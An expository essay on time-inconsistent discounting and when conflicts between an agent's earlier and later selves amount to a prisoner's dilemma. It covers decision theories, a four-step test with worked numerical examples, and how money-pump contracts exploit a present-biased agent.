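# The prisoner's dilemma between past and future selves

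## Time-inconsistent preferences and the prisoner's dilemma

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when the plan it prefers today will predictably not be the one it prefers when it has to act. For example, a woman may resolve on Sunday to get up early all week, knowing that on Tuesday she will prefer to sleep. Economists, psychologists and philosophers often describe such an agent as a series of selves, each of which is the agent at one time, with the preferences it has then. Sunday's self makes the plan, Tuesday's self carries it out or doesn't, and neither fully controls the other.

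The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In it, two players each make the choice that is better for them, and both end up worse off than they needed to be. An agent with time-inconsistent preferences might face the same problem if its earlier and later selves are treated as the players. If each self can gain a little at the other's expense, both might end up worse off, and an outsider might profit from their loss. It is much less clear whether the agent could prevent this without changing its preferences.

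### Discount functions

A discount function D(t) gives the weight that an agent puts on a reward t days away, with D(0) = 1. A reward that arrives in t days and is worth u on that day is worth D(t) × u today, and a stream of rewards is worth the sum of such terms.

Economists mostly use exponential discounting, D(t) = δᵗ, where δ is between 0 and 1 and each further day of delay multiplies the weight by δ. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, a paper on how an artificial general intelligence might discount, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue that this form follows from neither rationality nor how people behave. Economists chose it because it is easy to work with, and Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary.

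Exponential discounting does keep preferences stable over time. Suppose an agent will get either X tomorrow or Y the day after. Today it prefers X if δX > δ²Y. Tomorrow it will prefer X if X > δY, which is the same condition divided by δ, so the agent never changes its mind merely because a day has passed.

Hyperbolic discounting has the form D(t) = 1/(1+kt), where k sets the steepness. A reward's value falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. With k = 1, the first day of waiting removes half of the value, while the wait from day 10 to day 11 removes only a twelfth of what is left. In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, the philosopher Bermúdez gives the example of someone who won't wait until tomorrow for $11 instead of $10, but will probably wait from day 100 to day 101 for the extra dollar. An exponential discounter who takes $10 today over $11 tomorrow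 must also take $10 in 100 days over $11 in 101 days, but Bermúdez reports that most people don't choose this way.

The hyperbolic form causes trouble when day 100 eventually becomes today. Miller and Yampolskiy show this with an example that uses the weight 1/(1+t). On Monday, the agent knows that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday.

- Judged on Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 16 × 1/2 = 8. The 30 is two days away and worth 30 × 1/3 = 10. Monday's self wants to wait.
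- Judged on Tuesday, the 16 is available at once and worth 16. The 30 is one day away and worth 30 × 1/2 = 15. Tuesday's self takes the 16.

This is a preference reversal. The agent has learned nothing between Monday and Tuesday, and the sizes of the rewards and the discount function are the same. Only the date from which the agent discounts the rewards has changed. Anyone who knows the discount function, including the agent, can predict the reversal on Monday. Economists call the agent naive if it wrongly expects its later selves to follow its plan, and sophisticated if it predicts their choices correctly.

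Present bias is a simpler way to get the same effect. Here D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδᵗ for every delay of a day or more, where β is an extra factor below 1. Because β is the same for all these delays, it adds impatience only to choices between now and later.

The simplest present-biased agent has δ = 1, so it gives all later days the same weight. The example used throughout is an agent that gives the present day a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 0.45. The table compares its weights with those of an exponential discounter (δ = 0.5) and a hyperbolic discounter (k = 1).

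| Delay in days | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Example agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Suppose the example agent can choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 7.2 and 13.5, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 13.5, so it takes the 16. The agent plans to wait for any later reward that is larger, but when the earlier reward is available immediately, it waits only if the later one is more than 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as large. Its selves therefore disagree when the later reward is between 1 and about 2.2 times the earlier one.

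Costs work the same way, with the signs reversed. *Getting Rational Now or Later*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, asks readers whether they would rather do three hours of an unpleasant job on 24 March or four hours on 31 March, and predicts that most will pick the 24th without much thought. The example agent also prefers the 24th while both dates are in the future, because it weights the two burdens equally and three hours is less than four. On the morning of the 24th, however, the three hours count in full and the four hours count as only 1.8, so the agent puts the job off.

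Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that among discount functions that depend only on delay, only the exponential keeps plans stable. The condition about delay is easy to overlook. Eric Rasmusen, in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, warns that a discount rate that varies over time does not by itself create time inconsistency. For example, an agent could permanently assign a weight of 1/2 to a particular Tuesday and 1/3 to a particular Wednesday. On Tuesday it would still compare 8 with 10, so it would wait. The reversal occurs only if the agent restarts its schedule every morning, giving the new day the highest weight.

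Rasmusen also notes that the problem isn't simply impatience. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.1 is very impatient and takes the 16, but it already wanted the 16 on Monday, so its earlier and later selves agree. He adds that economists don't usually use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean discounting by a hyperbolic function, so it helps to check which formula a writer means by the phrase.

Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent who can freely borrow and lend at an interest rate i will discount money exponentially, with δ = 1/(1+i), however it feels about waiting. On Tuesday such an agent should choose the 30 and borrow against it, since almost any lender will advance more than 16. So the numbers in examples like these have to represent satisfaction enjoyed on the day, or money that the agent has no cheaper way of moving from one day to another. Access to credit also affects whether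 a real agent can be exploited, because an adversary offering terrible terms will fail if the agent can get better ones from a bank.

In Miller and Yampolskiy's view, an agent with such preferences is not irrational by the definition economists use. Under that definition, a rational agent has preferences that are complete and transitive (and, as a formality, reflexive), and acts to best satisfy them. Each self of the example agent can do this. Miller and Yampolskiy quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a person's history as "a succession of separate selves" whose preferences may be incompatible. They reason by analogy that an agent that disagrees with its own past need not be irrational, just as two people who want different things need not be. But two people who each act rationally can still do badly together, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard demonstration.

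### The prisoner's dilemma

Kuhn (2025), in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tells the usual story. Police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. Each cares much more about going free than about what happens to the other. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison for less time. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge.

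Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the accomplice, not with the police) and confessing as defecting. There are four possible payoffs to a player:

- T, the temptation, for defecting while the other cooperates;
- R, the reward, when both cooperate;
- P, the punishment, when both defect;
- S, the sucker's payoff, for cooperating while the other defects.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Only the order of the payoffs matters. The following table uses 4, 3, 1 and 0, and lists the row player's payoff first.

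| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column. So both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

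A conflict is a prisoner's dilemma only if each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When one party simply robs the other, neither condition holds for both parties, and calling the conflict a prisoner's dilemma would suggest remedies that don't apply. This matters for past and future selves, who act one after another and don't obviously have the same power to hurt each other.

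### What an agent values and how it chooses

The numbers in the table show the relevant part of each player's utility function, which describes what the player values and how much. A player's choice also depends on their decision theory, the rule they use to turn values and beliefs into a decision. A change in either the players' utility functions or their decision theories could lead to mutual cooperation.

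Suppose first that the players' values change, so that each cares about the other's payoff as much as its own. Each player then values an outcome at the sum of the two payoffs: 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

If Row is still selfish but plays against an exact copy of itself, in the same situation and with the same information, the copy will make the same decision as Row. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so a player whose decision rule takes this into account will cooperate even without caring about the copy. Oesterheld writes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that some decision theorists argue one should cooperate even with an opponent who is merely similar enough, an idea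 Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality. Others find this confused, arguing that the copy is in another cell and nothing Row does will change what it does there.

The rival decision theories differ largely in how they settle that dispute. In the textbook theory that Bermúdez describes, a rational agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The rivals disagree about which probabilities to use, or about what the agent is choosing. Four of these theories matter for the conflict between selves.

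- Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best. Against the copy it defects, because its own move has no effect on the copy's.
- Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. It cooperates with the copy, since its own cooperation is excellent evidence that the copy is cooperating too.
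- Under functional decision theory (FDT), which has a forerunner in timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. It also cooperates with the copy, but on the ground that one procedure produces both moves, so a correlation with no such link behind it would not move it.
- Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. It cooperates with copies if that was part of the best policy, and it keeps to the policy even when something it has since learned makes another act look better.

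Nate Soares's *Notes on can you control the past* describes the idea behind FDT in a way that makes it sound less like magic. He thinks his decision procedure controls the future of each of its instances, some of which may have run earlier, for example in the head of somebody predicting him. He doesn't think that he himself, with the wind on his face and his particular train of thought, can control the past.

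People understandably apply these theories when the players are selves, since the example agent's Monday and Tuesday selves are very nearly copies. They use the same discount function and presumably the same rule of choice. But each gives the most weight to its own day, which creates the conflict between them, and a theory that handles exact copies well may not handle copies who disagree.

The discount function is part of an agent's values. The example agent's weight of 0.45 on tomorrow reflects how much it cares about tomorrow, so switching to exponential weights would change its utility function, whereas keeping its weights and still following Monday's plan on Tuesday would change its decision rule. Under the textbook rule it would abandon the plan because, as Bermúdez explains, an agent following that rule considers only the utilities it assigns at the moment of choice. The high value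 it placed on the 30 on Monday doesn't affect its choice on Tuesday unless it still values the 30 that highly.

### The claim about past and future selves

The claim that connects these ideas comes from an argument about climate policy. On 8 May 2013, in a post titled *How should negative externalities be handled?*, the LessWrong user nigerweiss asked whether a government could do any good by intervening in markets, with carbon emissions as the main example. (A negative externality is a cost that a transaction imposes on people outside it.) Commenters then discussed whether people's willingness to pay is a fair measure of what a thing is worth, given how they discount the future, and later whether discounting is irrational at all.

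One commenter argued that caring less about the future is a valid utility function, and that hyperbolic discounting is too, although the function changes from moment to moment. A critic replied that preference reversals leave the discounter open to a money pump, a sequence of trades that are each acceptable when offered but together produce a sure loss, meaning less money on some date and more on none. The critic supported this with a pair of contracts over a Friday and a Saturday, and added that the agent could foresee the whole sequence and would still sign.

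The defender argues that the later preferences, even if predictable, are not part of the agent's current utility function, and that disregarding them is no more irrational than caring more about oneself than about other people. An adversary could exploit past and future selves by setting up a prisoner's dilemma between them, just as it could with two different people. The agent might adopt a decision theory that avoids this, but doing so would not change its utility function.

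The critic had a good objection to dividing a person into momentary selves. Deciding takes time, so nothing that exists only for an instant can decide anything, and a person is not a collection of separate agents. The usual case against intransitive preferences (liking A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A) also rests on a money pump, and any realistic money pump takes time to run. If saying that a different self made each trade excuses time-inconsistent preferences, it excuses intransitive preferences too. The defender replied that intransitive preferences can be exploited in a single step, before the self can change. That may be true, but it doesn't settle who counts as one agent.

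That objection matters when judging whether an agent is irrational, but it has little bearing on whether the agent can be exploited. Whether the example agent is described as one person or a thousand, the money leaves the same account, and an owner who wants to keep the money has the same problem.

The claim has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that values and decision rules are different things. The player facing its own copy already shows this, because it keeps its selfish values and gets a better result by following a different rule. The strong reading is that some decision theory would protect an agent with conflicting selves without changing its values. For that to be true, the example agent would have to keep its weights of 1 and 0.45, want whatever is on offer today as much as before, and still turn down the ruinous trade.

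## How to tell whether a conflict between selves is a prisoner's dilemma

Many conflicts between earlier and later selves are not prisoner's dilemmas, even when somebody ends up worse off. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, uses the two conditions already given as a strict definition, and calls a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do a dominant strategy. Applied to selves, the definition gives a test with four steps:

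1. List the selves who have a move. A self that only has an opinion about another self's choice is not a player.
2. Write down each player's payoff for every combination of moves, using the preferences it has at the time it moves.
3. Check that each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do (T > R and P > S).
4. Check that every player prefers the outcome where all cooperate to the outcome where all defect (R > P).

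### A single preference reversal

The example agent's choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday fails at the first step because only Tuesday's self has a move. Monday's self would like Tuesday's self to wait, but can neither take the 16 nor refuse it.

| | Value to Monday's self | Value to Tuesday's self |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's self takes the 16 | 7.2 | 16 |
| Tuesday's self waits for the 30 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

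If Tuesday's self takes the 16, it gains 2.5 and Monday's self loses 6.3. Neither outcome is better for both of them, so they can't both gain by cooperating. Wednesday's self would have enjoyed the 30, so it loses too, but it has no move either.

A decision theory that recommends cooperation because both players will do better gives Tuesday's self no reason to wait, since waiting makes that self worse off by its own preferences.

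### A temptation that comes up twice

Suppose the agent is training for a race on Saturday, with one session on Monday and another on Tuesday. Skipping a session gives it 6 more units of pleasure that day but 10 fewer on Saturday, after both selves have chosen. Training counts as cooperating and skipping as defecting.

- A self that skips its own session gets 6 at once and counts Saturday's loss as 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. Skipping is worth +1.5 to it.
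- If Tuesday's self skips, both the pleasure and the harm are still in the future for Monday's self. It values them at 0.45 × 6 − 0.45 × 10 = −1.8.
- If Monday's self skips, the pleasure is over by Tuesday and only the harm remains. To Tuesday's self this is worth −4.5.

Adding these up gives the following table, with the earlier self's payoff first.

| | Later self trains | Later self skips |
|---|---|---|
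| Earlier self trains | 0, 0 | −1.8, 1.5 |
| Earlier self skips | 1.5, −4.5 | −0.3, −3 |

The earlier self's payoffs, from best to worst, are 1.5, 0, −0.3 and −1.8, and the later self's are 1.5, 0, −3 and −4.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each self gains 1.5 by skipping, whatever the other does, but if both skip they get −0.3 and −3, which is worse than the 0 each would get if both trained.

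The earlier self only just qualifies, since it prefers mutual training by 0.3. If the pleasure were 7 instead of 6, it would gain 2.5 from its own skipping and lose only 1.35 from the later self's. It would then prefer that both skip, which would leave the later self worse off by 2, and the conflict would fail step 4. With a harm of 10, the conflict is a prisoner's dilemma only if the pleasure is between 4.5 and about 6.2. Below that range neither self wants to skip, and above it the earlier self has nothing to gain from a bargain.

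The range is wider when the temptation comes up more often. Suppose n selves each have a session before the race, and write p for the pleasure, h for the harm and β for the weight of 0.45. All of them prefer universal training to universal skipping if

p < nβh / (1 + (n − 1)β).

With a harm of 10, the upper limit is about 6.2 for two selves, 8.9 for ten and 9.6 for thirty. As the number of selves grows, the limit approaches 10, where skipping would be worthwhile even for an agent that weighted every day equally. So a habit with many occasions is more likely to pass the test than a temptation that comes up twice.

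In the table, Tuesday's self doesn't care about Monday's pleasure once it is over. If Tuesday's self also gave past days a weight of 0.45, Monday's skipping would lower its payoff by 1.8 instead of 4.5, and its payoffs would match the earlier self's. The result would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

An exponential discounter can't face this dilemma, because its selves agree. If Tuesday's self will want to skip training, Monday's self already approves. Monday's self therefore prefers both skipping to both training, so the case fails step 4.

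Andreou considers a related objection in the case of saving for retirement, where each self wants a comfortable old age but would rather leave the saving to later selves. The objection is that an agent who cares more about near selves than distant ones seems to have no reason to want the near ones to sacrifice for the distant ones. Andreou replies that such an agent can still prefer a distant self's necessities to a nearer self's small luxuries. If the agent's discount rate falls with delay, it can also want to spend this paycheck and save the next one.

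### How much the selves have to care about each other

The philosopher Natalie Gold approaches the dilemma through the economics of pollution. A person who stops polluting bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everybody else. Experimenters reproduce this in public goods games, where players pay into a pot and the experimenter multiplies the money and divides it equally among them. With four players and a pot that doubles, a player who puts in £1 gets back 50p, while the other three receive £1.50 between them.

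In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, Gold applies this to a smoker. If the smoker quits today, today's self loses the enjoyment of a cigarette, while much or all of the benefit goes to selves near the end of the smoker's life. Today's self would most like to smoke now and quit tomorrow, but tomorrow's self will feel the same way. The runner in the earlier example has the same problem, because the self who trains weighs the burden of a session at 6 and its benefit at 4.5.

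A self that cared only about its own day would have no such dilemma. An example in Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, taken from earlier work with the economist Robert Sugden, shows this. Jo has an exam on day 3 and can study or rest on days 1 and 2. Each day of study lowers that day's payoff by 3 and raises day 3's payoff by 5.

If each self counts only its own experience, the selves on days 1 and 2 each get −3 from studying and 0 from resting, so both prefer that neither studies. The self on day 3 suffers when they rest, but it has no move, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

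Gold then supposes that each self cares about all three days but gives its own day double weight. If both study, the self on day 1 counts its own cost as −6, the other self's cost as −3 and the benefit as 10, which makes 1. The remaining payoffs follow in the same way:

| | Day 2: study | Day 2: rest |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: study | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Day 1: rest | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now each self does better by resting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer studying on both days to resting on both. If each self weighted all days equally, a day of study would cost 3 and return 5, so both would study and there would again be no dilemma. With these numbers, there is a dilemma only if each self gives other days between about 0.43 and 0.6 of the weight it gives its own. Gold's double weighting corresponds to 0.5. The training example has the same ratio of cost to benefit, so the same range applies,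 and the example agent's weight of 0.45 is within it.

Players who care about each other can still be in a prisoner's dilemma, because the dilemma requires that they want different things, and this can happen even if none of them is selfish. Andreou illustrates the point with a case from Peter Vanderschraaf, in which perfectly selfless angels survive a shipwreck with one biscuit. Each leaves the whole biscuit for the others, so nobody eats.

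### Cases that come close

Gold also describes a pass-or-fail version of Jo's exam, in which only studying on both days earns the 10. If the selves keep their double weights, a self whose partner studies gets 1 by studying and −3 by resting, while a self whose partner rests does better by resting too. Resting is no longer dominant, so the case fails step 3. The self on day 1 can study as long as it correctly expects the next self to follow. (Gold analyses this version using each self's own experience alone, and on that measure resting is still the better choice for each.)

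A second example, which Gold takes from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, also fails step 3, though it ends badly for nearly every self. You have to write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. Each Saturday's self gives its own film double weight and naively expects the next self to write the report. The first self compares 6 for its own film with 5 for the next one, and goes to the film. The second compares 10 with 8 and the third compares 16 with 13, so they go too. The fourth has to write the report and misses the best film.

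That is the worst outcome for every self except the third, which would do worse only if it wrote the report. But going out is not a dominant strategy. If the second self knew that the third would go out, it would write the report, because losing 10 now is better than losing 13 in week 4. An agent with correct expectations therefore finishes in week 2. Correct expectations don't help the runner, because Monday's self does better by skipping even when it knows what Tuesday's self will do.

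Andreou's most unusual case involves no present bias. J wants to be slim enough for his old trousers, and none of his selves favours itself over the others. Each self notices that one bite of brownie gives J some pleasure and makes no visible difference to his figure, so each takes a bite. After a few hundred bites, J is no slimmer. Andreou counts this as a prisoner's dilemma but notes that some definitions exclude players who share all their goals.

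J's selves can get into this position only because their shared preferences are circular, or intransitive. Suppose every self abstains at first, and then they switch to eating one at a time. If eating is always the better choice, each switch is an improvement by the ranking they all share. A ranking that wasn't circular would then put everyone eating above everyone abstaining, and step 4 would fail. J, however, prefers 2 bites to 1, 3 to 2 and so on up to 300, yet prefers 1 bite to 300. His problem would remain even if a single self made all the choices at once.

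The same argument applies to any group of selves who rank every outcome alike. If their shared ranking isn't circular, they cannot be in a strict prisoner's dilemma, however badly they do.

### The dispute over internal dilemmas

Philosophers have disagreed about whether one person can contain a prisoner's dilemma. In *Weakness of Will and the Free-Rider Problem*, Elster (1985) described the study of economic relations within a person as still at the programmatic stage. Elster also drew on a distinction between temporal externalities and time preferences, both of which the runner's dilemma needs. A temporal externality is an effect of today's act on how a later day goes, such as the 10 that the runner loses on Saturday. A time preference is the weight that today's self gives to that later day, such as 0.45.

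Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the common assumption that a theory of rational choice is much easier to give for one person than for a group. A person often has several values that rank the options differently. According to *Multiple utility concepts* (Musialik and Musialik, 2019), Kavka suggested that sometimes each value has its own subagent, and that the person's choice is the outcome of a game between the subagents, such as an internal prisoner's dilemma. On the conventional view, the person instead weights the values, adds them up and picks the option with the highest total.

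Moreh commented on this article in *Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?* (1993). Kavka defended the idea in a short reply, *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated* (1993).

Kavka's subagents are harder to test than successive selves. Successive selves' moves are easy to tell apart because they happen at different times, for example one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Subagents' moves are hardest to separate when the subagents want different things at the same moment, like the thirsty man in Plato's *Republic* who wants to drink and also wants not to. Peterson (2015), in *The inner struggle*, treats that man's decision as the outcome of a game between a thirsty subagent and a non-thirsty one. But the man makes only one choice, to drink or not, and it isn't obvious which part of it belongs to which subagent. If he can simply weigh his thirst against his reasons for not drinking, there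 is only one player and therefore no game.

Musialik and Musialik find Kavka's idea promising, partly because players in a game don't need a common scale for their values. They object mainly that the payoff tables are ad hoc. A writer can show that a person has an internal prisoner's dilemma simply by choosing numbers that rank in the right order, so the numbers should come from an account of what each player prefers.

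The training example shows why step 2 matters. Its payoffs all follow from a pleasure of 6, a harm of 10 and a weight of 0.45, and a small change in any of them can remove the dilemma. Anyone who claims that a real person or machine is in a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs estimates of those three quantities, not just a story about temptation and regret.

### The same trouble without unusual discounting

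Successive selves can defeat each other even without time-inconsistent discounting. In 1963 Samuelson described a colleague who refused a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. The hundred together have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 0.04% chance of an overall loss. Samuelson proved that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth the other tosses could leave them with, they would also refuse the hundred.

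Suppose the colleague gets the hundred offers one at a time and learns the result of each toss before the next offer. By the last offer, the other tosses are over, so he is deciding about a single toss and refuses it. At the 99th offer he can predict that refusal, so he is again deciding about a single toss and refuses. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer, back to the first. He ends up with no tosses, although he would rather have had all hundred.

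His attitude to risk stays the same, and he doesn't discount the future. His selves disagree because the first faces a hundred undecided tosses and the last faces only one.

The last self has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, because it does better by refusing whatever the others did, yet it too would rather have had all hundred tosses than none. The first self does not have these payoffs, because it would rather accept if it could count on the later selves to accept. The sequence as a whole therefore fails step 3, even though it ends in the outcome that all the selves wanted to avoid. Changing the colleague's discount function would not help him.

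In other cases the selves agree about everything except what to expect of each other. The 2026 post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* compares two people who think of themselves as hard-working and keep staying up late. Charlie would work better if she rested, but she would feel guilty about going to bed after a slow day, so none of her selves is willing to be the one who rests. Dean would rest if he thought it would help, but he doesn't believe tomorrow's self will use the rest to work hard.

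The post models Dean's problem as a game in which all the selves share one reward function. Each self picks the act it expects to produce the most reward, given what it believes its successors will do. This can go wrong. Suppose three acts give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 a day, and each further day of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Every self believes that its successors will keep choosing 1 if it does, but will choose 0 forever if it tries anything else. Switching to 2 would gain 1 today and lose 1 on every later day, for a total discounted loss of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. So each self stays at 1. The belief that successors will also stay at 1 is correct, and no self ever tests the belief about what would happen after a switch.

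These selves could have had 2 a day. They are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they all rank the outcomes in the same way and the ranking isn't circular. Each self does best by staying at 1 only because of what it believes about the others. The post also questions whether the threat that keeps them at 1 is credible. If one self did choose 2, its successors would have no obvious reason to punish it, since by punishing it they would lose the reward they all want. The post suggests that the threat might be credible in an agent whose whole identity was based on distrust. An agent like Dean needs to change what the selves believe about each other, not the utility function or the discounting.

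### Whether the later self can repay the earlier one

One objection applies even to the runner. Monday's self can help or harm Tuesday's self, but by Tuesday, nothing can make Monday go better or worse. Influence seems to run only from the earlier self to the later one, which would make the situation a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide something and the other receives what is left. If the earlier self cooperated, it could expect nothing in return.

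The objection would be correct if a self's payoff were only what it experiences on its own day. Monday's self would then get 6 from skipping and 0 from training, whatever Tuesday's self did. Similarly, in Gold's table of Jo's experiences, neither of the selves who could study gets anything from the other's work.

Payoffs in game theory, however, represent what a player prefers, and people can have preferences about days they won't be there to enjoy. Monday's self cares about Saturday, and Saturday goes better if Tuesday's self trains, so Monday's self counts that training as a gain when it chooses. In Jo's case, the day 2 self can't repay the day 1 self directly either, but both care about the exam result and can contribute to it, which is enough to produce the ordering in the table.

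The objection is right about many real conflicts. When the pleasure is 7, Monday's self benefits even if both selves skip, and Tuesday's self can offer nothing that would change its mind. The same is true in the training example when a self gives later days a weight below about 0.43. It is also true of a single night of drinking before work, because the next day's self has a headache and no decision to make. In each case the earlier self takes advantage of the later one, which would need some protection other than a bargain.

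The objection is also right that the order of moves matters. Gold compares successive selves with two farmers described by the philosopher David Hume. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's help, but the first to receive help will have no reason to return it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Elster makes a similar point about repeated games. Players have no incentive to cooperate in a round they know is the last, so they have none in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

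The second player sees the first player's move and can plan to copy it, which isn't possible when both move at once. If Monday's self could rely on Tuesday's self to copy it, it would train, because training would give it 0 and skipping −0.3. But once Monday's self has trained, Tuesday's self gets 0 from training and 1.5 from skipping, so it skips. Monday's self can predict this, so it skips too.

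## How an adversary turns the conflict into a sure loss

The runner's two selves get into a prisoner's dilemma only if the pleasure of skipping and the harm on Saturday happen to be the right size. An adversary doesn't have to rely on luck, because it sets the terms of the trades it offers. The critic in the LessWrong discussion showed how this could work with two contracts:

- Some time before Friday, the agent agrees to pay $55 on Friday in return for $100 on Saturday.
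- On Friday, the agent agrees to take $50 at once and pay $105 on Saturday.

| | Friday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| First contract | −$55 | +$100 |
| Second contract | +$50 | −$105 |
| Both together | −$5 | −$5 |

The agent buys Saturday money with the first contract and sells it back for less with the second. The result is a sure loss of $5 on each day.

### The payoffs

The self that sees the first contract is the earlier self, and Friday's self is the later one. Suppose the agent spends money on the day it arrives and has no other way to move it between days. The example agent's earlier self gives Friday and Saturday the same weight, 0.45, because both are in the future.

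- The first contract is worth 0.45 × (100 − 55) = 20.25 to it.
- The second contract is worth 0.45 × (50 − 105) = −24.75 to it.

The later self counts Friday in full and Saturday at 0.45.

- The second contract is worth 50 − 0.45 × 105 = 2.75 to it.
- The first contract is worth 0.45 × 100 − 55 = −10 to it.

Neither contract changes the value of the other, so when the agent signs both, each self's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two contracts. Refusing counts as cooperating and signing as defecting. The earlier self's payoff is listed first.

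| | Later self refuses | Later self signs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self refuses | 0, 0 | −24.75, 2.75 |
| Earlier self signs | 20.25, −10 | −4.5, −7.25 |

This passes all four steps of the test. Each self has a signature to give or withhold. The earlier self does better by 20.25 if it signs, whatever the later self does, and the later self does better by 2.75. Yet both prefer the outcome where neither signs. (Saturday's self also loses $5, but it has no move.)

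The same reasoning applies to any pair of trades offered to two different selves, as long as neither trade affects the value of the other. If each self gains from its own trade, accepting is a dominant strategy for both. If the trades together produce a sure loss, every self that cares about the days involved would prefer that neither trade had happened. These two conditions define a prisoner's dilemma, so a money pump of this kind always creates one.

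The exploit also works without the example agent's unusually simple discount function. An adversary can offer the first contract a week ahead to an agent with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1+1.2t). Friday is then 7 days away, weighted 1/9.4, and Saturday is 8 days away, weighted 1/10.6. The $55 payment counts as 5.85 and the $100 receipt as 9.43, so the agent signs. On Friday, Saturday's weight is 1/2.2. The $105 payment now counts as 47.73, less than the $50 the agent would receive that day, so it signs the second contract too. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, because signing both contracts is worth −1.00 to the earlier self and −7.27 to the later one, while signing neither would be worth 0 to each.

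A slightly more patient agent, with weights of 1/(1+t), would refuse the second contract because it would count the $105 as 52.50. But if the adversary paid $53 instead of $50, the agent would sign both contracts and lose $2 on Friday and $5 on Saturday.

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives a version in units of well-being, adapted from a 1996 paper by Mulligan. Alice expects 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday, with Wednesday only a day away, she values it at 0.2.

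1. On Monday she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday, which she values at 24. She now expects 40 and 90.
2. On Tuesday she gives up 40 of Thursday's units, which she now values at 8, for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 and 50.

Ahmed also proves more generally that an agent that restarts the same discount schedule every day is exploitable in this way if and only if the schedule isn't exponential.

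### The largest spread

The adversary gains only $10 at the original prices. It can gain much more by setting each price close to the most the agent will accept.

Suppose each contract is for $100 paid on Saturday. The earlier self weights the two days equally, so it will pay any Friday price below $100. The later self will sell the same $100 for anything above $45 on Friday. The adversary can therefore charge the earlier self $99.99 and pay the later self $45.01. Saturday's payments cancel out, and the agent loses $54.98 on Friday, even though each self gains a cent or less from the contract it signs.

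If the agent gives every later day a weight of β, the spread between the two prices can approach 1 − β for each dollar of Saturday money. With β = 0.9, that is almost $10 on every $100. The adversary can repeat the trades every week, and the critic claimed that it could extract an arbitrarily large amount this way. In practice, the agent's wealth limits the loss, and the agent would probably stop valuing each dollar the same as it ran out of money.

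For other discount functions, the spread depends on when the adversary offers the first contract. If it does so n days before Friday, the earlier self will pay up to D(n+1)/D(n) for each dollar of Saturday money, and the later self will accept anything above D(1). The largest spread on $100 is therefore

100 × [D(n+1)/D(n) − D(1)].

With the weights 1/(1+1.2t), this is about $19 if the adversary makes the offer on Thursday, $43 if a week ahead, and $51 if 30 days ahead. The further off the two days are, the more alike they seem to the agent, and the more it will pay to move money from one to the other. The example agent treats all future days alike, so the adversary gains nothing by making the offer earlier than Thursday.

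Some agents are less impatient about a delay that starts now than about one that starts later, and the adversary reverses the order of the trades against them. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender mentions an agent that gives three successive periods weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24. At the start, $100 in the third period is worth $48 of second-period money to this agent. Once the second period arrives, it is worth $50. An adversary could buy the $100 at the start for just over $48 of second-period money, then sell it back in the second period for just under $50, making almost $2.

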